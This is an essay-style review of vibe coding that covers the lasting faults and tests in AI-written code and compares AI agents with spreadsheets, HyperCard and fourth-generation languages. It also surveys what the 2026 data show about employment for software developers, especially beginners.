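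In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to faults after they enter a project. They ran automatic checkers before and after each of 302,600 changes that AI had written or helped to write in established public projects. The changes introduced 484,366 issues, but 89.3 per cent were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong. Between 7.5 and 14.8 per cent of changes introduced an issue, depending on the AI tool.

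Some of the issues stopped programs from working. In software for Intel's depth-sensing cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named value but never defined the name. The program failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer corrected it more than three weeks later. Of the issues that the researchers tracked, 22.7 per cent were still in the latest versions of the projects. Some were recent, so there had been little time to fix them. But these projects had maintainers, and issues may well last longer in a club's website if nobody reads its code.

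People still do most of the repairs to agent-written code in shared projects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that they make almost nine in ten of the later changes. Whether such code needs more changes than human code depends on the project and the measurement method. In one project, people or agents later modified 17 per cent of the AI-written lines and 93 per cent of the human ones, while in another the figures were 73 and 1 per cent. Mao and colleagues found more follow-up work on AI code over 90 days, though a few cases accounted for much of it.

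Many AI-built projects stop changing quickly. In Deng and colleagues' collection, all recorded changes to 68 per cent of the projects fell within 30 days. Some of these were finished and others had only just begun, so the figure does not show how many were abandoned. Still, a site could stay online with its members' data after its author had lost interest, and nobody would fix a flaw found the following year.

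Some people plan to replace the code instead of repairing it. *Where Did the Variability Go?* (2026) cites studies in which people treated vibe-coded software as disposable and had the AI regenerate it when they wanted something different. This works for a page that stores no data, but a new version of the club's site would still have to read the old payments correctly, and the treasurer would have to remember every rule that had been added, including the half-price fee for students.

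Nobody knows yet whether it costs less to maintain vibe-coded software or to replace it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, found no measurements of what such software costs to maintain over three to five years, or of when replacing it becomes cheaper. The term "vibe coding" dates only from February 2025, so researchers have not had time to collect these measurements.

### Agents that test and audit

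Agents now write tests much more often. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 public projects whose authors called them vibe-coded. Of those created in February and March 2025, 18.2 per cent contained tests, compared with 72.2 per cent of those created in October and November 2026. Nearly half of the projects with tests had them from the first recorded version, and in a typical project with tests, a quarter of all changes involved the tests. This suggests that testing was part of the development work.

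Across the whole period, 52.8 per cent of the projects had tests, slightly fewer than the 57.0 per cent in a group of other projects of similar age, size and popularity. The difference could easily be due to chance. By early 2026 more than three-quarters of new projects on GitHub used coding agents, so the other group can't be treated as human work. Among the most popular projects, about 90 per cent had tests.

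Web applications are probably less likely than the average project to have tests. Websites are usually written in JavaScript, TypeScript and HTML. Only 40 per cent of the projects written mainly in JavaScript or TypeScript had tests, and only 21 per cent of those written mainly in HTML. The researchers didn't assess whether the tests were any good. A useful test for the club would check that a student still owes $15 after the agent changes the payments page. A second test would log in as one member and try to view another member's debt, but the agent will write that test only if it recognises the need.

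AI can also find existing flaws. Agents did most of the searching in Deng and colleagues' audit, using an average of about 39 minutes of computing time per application. An untrained person could ask for an audit like this before publishing a site. The request should probably be specific, because telling the agent in general terms to review its changes did little to improve its work in the repeated runs.

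The treasurer would then have to decide what to do with the results. Of the 2,125 possible flaws that remained after the researchers removed duplicates, 44 per cent failed later checks. An agent did most of this checking, but the two researchers rejected 101 flaws that it had accepted. The treasurer could ask for repairs to everything on the list, but a repair might break something that worked. The researchers didn't test how many of the 1,186 confirmed flaws an agent could repair safely.

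## Is AI coding the same story again?

Some writers think AI coding is the same story again. Riehle, a software engineering researcher, argued in *The future of vibe coding, if any* (April 2026) that vibe coding is another label for end-user programming. People have long written programs for their own needs, most successfully in Excel, without software engineers' working practices. AI agents now let them do so outside Excel, for home automation or a company's workflows. Riehle expects "a new London Whale" (JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss, in which spreadsheet errors played a part), perhaps one that melts down a power plant, and hopes toolmakers will invest in automatic checks before that happens.

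ddrake, in *Spreadsheets were the original agentic coding*, makes the same comparison more cheerfully. Spreadsheets let accountants do calculations that would otherwise have needed a program in a language like C, and AI agents let designers build web applications they couldn't have coded themselves. Both produce a lot of bad code, but ddrake doubts that anyone would prefer a world without spreadsheets.

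### What carries over

ddrake imagines a hospital employee called Lisa, who assigns codes to medical procedures so that insurers will pay for them. She knows that one insurer rejects a claim for an appendectomy unless it has a special code, and she corrects these claims by hand. With an AI agent, she could make a small program that applies each insurer's rules, and change it whenever an insurer did. Lisa resembles Laura, the accountant who knew why her budget looked odd, and Bertman, the doctor who wrote Amazing Charts. All three know things that a programmer would have to ask about. This is the best-supported part of the comparison.

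Lisa also runs into a familiar problem when she asks the AI to allow for a Dr Jones, who always writes one code instead of another. The program will then change that code on every claim from Dr Jones, even if it was right, and Lisa's successor may not know why.

Riehle's point about missing checks was true of most spreadsheets but is becoming less true of AI-built software. Most new vibe-coded projects on GitHub now contain tests, though those written in common web languages are less likely to. Offices have relied on some spreadsheets for years, but hardly any vibe-coded software is even two years old.

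The London Whale is a poor measure of how dangerous poorly checked spreadsheets are. Riehle attributes the whole $6.2 billion loss to poor checking of spreadsheets, but the faulty formula removed at most one warning.

ddrake also considers the objection that AI agents are so powerful that they differ from spreadsheets in kind. The reply is that people once said the same about chess, then Go, then conversation, and changed their minds each time a computer managed it. But that history is about what computers can do. Whether a mistake in a website harms more people than a mistake in a workbook is a separate question.

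### What is new

An AI agent can write almost any kind of program, whereas most earlier tools limited what their users could build. Mecham could make a budget spreadsheet but needed Brown to turn it into standalone software. Visual Basic and Delphi users could build much more, but only if they learned to write code. Krings and colleagues cite a description of such obstacles as walls, where users have to stop and learn a lot before going further. Researchers had tried to lower the walls by simplifying the tools. Krings and colleagues argue that vibe coding changes the user's relationship to the system rather than simplifying it.

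TidBITS's *Decades After HyperCard, AI Is Democratizing Development Again* is a technology writer's account of getting past such a wall. He had dropped a university programming course after a week, and later used HyperCard to publish the TidBITS newsletter. In 2025 he tried to build an iPhone app that would photograph runners at the finish line and put their times on the pictures. He had trouble getting the AI model he was using to handle the camera's orientation, among other things. In spring 2026 he quickly solved these problems with Claude Code, on a $20-a-month subscription. The app now works well enough to be a backup for the main timing system.

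He also claims that every earlier attempt to open up programming either faded or became so complex and expensive that only professionals could master it. HyperCard did fade. From 1992, Apple supplied new Macs with only a read-only player and charged $199 for the full program. But Excel is an obvious exception, since it is still in use and most of its users are not programmers.

AI coding still has limits. *Software as Content* (2026) notes that a vibe coder still needs an idea for a product, which rules out people who don't think of their problems in terms of software. A TidBITS reader argued that AI won't open up development, because the hard part is stating a problem clearly and breaking it into steps. The article's author replied that programmers have no monopoly on that kind of thinking. The history of spreadsheets supports him, since Jeremy worked out the structure of his business plans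 by filling in a grid. But another reader, whose latest AI-written project has more than 15,000 lines, said that a programming background was essential to keep it stable. Customers also overwhelmed Bradbury and Oates, and a better coding tool would not have answered them all.

Another difference is that a spreadsheet shows its intermediate values. The treasurer's workbook shows each member's debt beside the payment, while the website calculates the debts in code that the treasurer will probably never open. This difference matters less for wrong numbers, because Excel normally hides its formulas too, and displaying them doesn't necessarily help people find errors. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which end-user programmers had trouble understanding both AI output and spreadsheets made by other people. For the treasurer, a new AI-built website is much like a workbook inherited from a stranger.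 The difference matters more for access control, because a missing rule about who may read the debts doesn't produce an odd-looking number that someone might notice.

An AI-built application can also be public from its first day. WordPress plugins are a better precedent for this than Excel workbooks and Access databases, which usually stayed inside an organisation. WordPress.org at least reviews the plugins in its directory and can send out fixes. The treasurer's website has neither protection. Most of the AI-built applications that Deng and colleagues audited had flaws an attacker could use. One TidBITS reader, a developer for 30 years, hoped AI would do for ordinary people what HyperCard had done, but expected software on the internet to bring a new wave of security problems.

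The strongest reason to expect a different outcome is that an agent can explain, test and maintain what it writes. The TidBITS author had the AI interview him so it could write a specification. He only vaguely understood automated tests, so he asked for an explanation and then told the AI to create and run some. No earlier tool could do this. The nearest equivalent was a helpful colleague like Ray, who made budget templates for his department. But Ray knew how the department worked, while an agent has only its general training, the files and what the user types.

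How much this helps depends on the user and on the agent's accuracy. The TidBITS writer had worked with developers on large web projects, so he had some idea of what to ask for, but a treasurer may never have heard of automated tests. When researchers asked three AI tools to explain the code about royal marriages, all three got its purpose nearly backwards.

### Will users still need code?

Before the term "vibe coding" existed, Sarkar (2023) asked in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* what use code would still be to people who could simply ask AI for what they wanted. Research on end-user programming had mostly tried to help people use formal systems, which are predictable and have strict rules, as spreadsheet formulas do. Sarkar assumed that AI would spread end-user programming to many more tasks. The essay gives eight possible reasons to keep code.

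| Reason | An example from the club |
|---|---|
| Limited abilities | The AI gets a fee wrong and the treasurer has to correct the formula |
| Control | Code can specify exactly which records the program looks up |
| Agency | A treasurer who writes the formula feels responsible for the result |
| Awareness of the possible | Someone who has used formulas realises that a computer could also work out the late fees |
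| Explanation | The formula shows where a total came from |
| Debugging | A missing dollar sign is easier to find in the formula than by discussing it |
| Trust | The treasurer knows that `SUM` adds correctly |
| Illusion of informality | A request precise enough to work may itself be a kind of programming |

The first reason has weakened most. In one of Sarkar's examples of failure, an AI system was asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. It counted the games played in the city because it used the column for the host city instead of the winner. Sarkar expected such mistakes to become rarer, but thought that people would then ask for harder things. The race-timing app fits this pattern. Its author began to imagine photographs and video once the basic stopwatch worked, and now wonders whether the app could read the runners' numbers. Sarkar also doubted that code would help these users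 much when the AI failed, since they already found code difficult.

Control over a coding agent seems to help only people who know what to specify. In Deng and colleagues' tests, detailed technical instructions made the agent's code less secure.

How well people can understand, debug and trust AI-written software now depends on which tool they use. A spreadsheet agent writes formulas that a treasurer can check, but a typical AI-built website has far too much code for an untrained person to read. Vibe coders have largely stopped reading code, and no one has yet found a reliable substitute, though tests like those Thorne and Sarkar proposed in 2025 may become one.

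The last reason has held up well. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* supports Sarkar's suspicion that using these systems well takes skill. However, many more people can write clearly than can program, and they don't have to write in English. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* concludes from the Romanian school-trips app that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help if they use the tool well.

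Sarkar also discusses Alan Blackwell's model, in which people automate a task if they expect that doing so will save more attention than it takes, allowing for the risk that it won't work. If an AI agent reduced the work on the permit clerk's database from 80 hours to four, the time saved on the quarterly report alone would make up for that work in four months instead of almost seven years. Many programs that weren't worth writing before would become worthwhile, and somebody would have to maintain the ones that stayed in use.

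### The last programmer

People were predicting the end of programming before most of these tools existed. *The Last One* (Tebbutt, 1981), an article in a British computer magazine, described a system of the same name that two men had created in Somerset. Given a design, it would produce a bug-free BASIC program, and Tebbutt suggested that it could be the last program a human ever wrote.

Larger companies were buying fourth-generation languages. In a third-generation language such as COBOL, a programmer writes out the steps of a calculation. In a fourth-generation one, the user mostly describes the result and leaves the steps to the computer. James Martin, a well-known writer on computing, compared languages by setting the same task in each, which was to give a 6 per cent rise to every engineer whose job ratings averaged 7 or better. The COBOL solution took a dozen pages, and the one in Mark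 IV, an early fourth-generation language, took a page or two. A developer of NOMAD, another fourth-generation language, did it in a single statement. The Santa Fe railroad adopted one called MAPPER because it thought teaching railway experts to use the language would be easier than teaching programmers how a railway worked.

INPUT's *Market Analysis*, a market research report from the 1980s, forecast that sales of these languages would grow by 32 per cent a year for the rest of the decade, enough to quadruple the market in five years. It also asked whether the languages were a panacea or part of the problem. Some became part of ordinary computing. SQL, the language of the treasurer's Access query, is usually counted among them, and professional programmers use it every day.

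*Application development without programmers* (Martin, 1982) contains the best-known forecast. In the preface, which Willison (2025) quotes, Martin argued that computers had become cheaper than people and that the number of programmers per computer was falling fast, so most computers would "have to work at least in part without programmers". This was right. By 2003 only a small fraction of the Americans who used a computer at work were programmers. Despite the book's title, Martin had not predicted that programmers would disappear.

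The US government revised its job categories during the spreadsheet and Visual Basic years, so no consistent official count shows how the number of programming jobs changed. But the profession clearly survived. WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook* (2026), which republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, puts the number of software developers at 1,717,800 in 2025.

The narrower occupation of "computer programmer" has done much worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that it would lose 7,200 jobs, or 6 per cent, between 2024 and 2034, which implies that about 120,000 people had this job in 2024. The official count for 2012 was 439,000, but the two figures come from different surveys, and many of the missing programmers probably became "developers" without changing what they did. Vault, a careers publisher, lists users who write their own programs as one cause of the decline,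 along with AI and outsourcing, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

### Programming jobs in 2026

End-user tools probably did little harm to programmers' jobs, because programmers were scarce and the tools were mostly used for work that would otherwise have waited for the IT department. The tools also created work for professionals, such as rebuilding overloaded Access databases and converting old Visual Basic programs.

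AI agents also do the professionals' own work. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports GitHub figures showing that agents take part in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. Agents can also do much of the rebuilding and converting. The earlier period isn't a clean test, because computers became far cheaper and the internet arrived. Demand for programmers might have grown just as much without spreadsheets.

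The employment data for 2026 are mixed. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, found that American job postings for software developers had risen by almost 15 per cent since February 2025, when Claude Code came out, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent. Software postings were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level. Postings for jobs exposed to AI had started to fall before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI can't explain the whole decline, and it may not explain the recovery either. The recovery may be over. In November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled, based on data that include openings at more than 9,000 technology companies.

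The evidence is clearer for young people. Tech Times UK, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its 2024 level. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026, found no widespread job losses across the economy. But across all kinds of work exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

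Figures for all developers can hide a drop in the hiring of beginners. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) points out that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by another 10.2 per cent by 2035. But senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the rise in software job postings in the year to May 2026.

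Steve Yegge, a programmer whom ddrake discusses, had predicted roughly the opposite. He thought untrained people would soon produce so much code that companies would need more junior engineers to review it. The history of spreadsheets offers little support for this, since few companies seem to have paid anyone to review them.

Earlier tools also brought people into the profession. *Vibe coding and BASIC* describes how its author wrote games as a child on a Dragon 32, a 1980s home computer. BASIC had no simple command to detect whether the player had pressed the joystick's fire button, so the program had to read a particular location in memory. Learning such things was exciting, and many of the British programmers the author now meets began the same way. Bradbury and Ryland also started with BASIC.

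A vibe coder can make a game without learning how the computer works, although the TidBITS author says building apps with AI has taught him a lot about software development. Vibe coders who want to become professionals will be applying for junior jobs, which have become harder to get.
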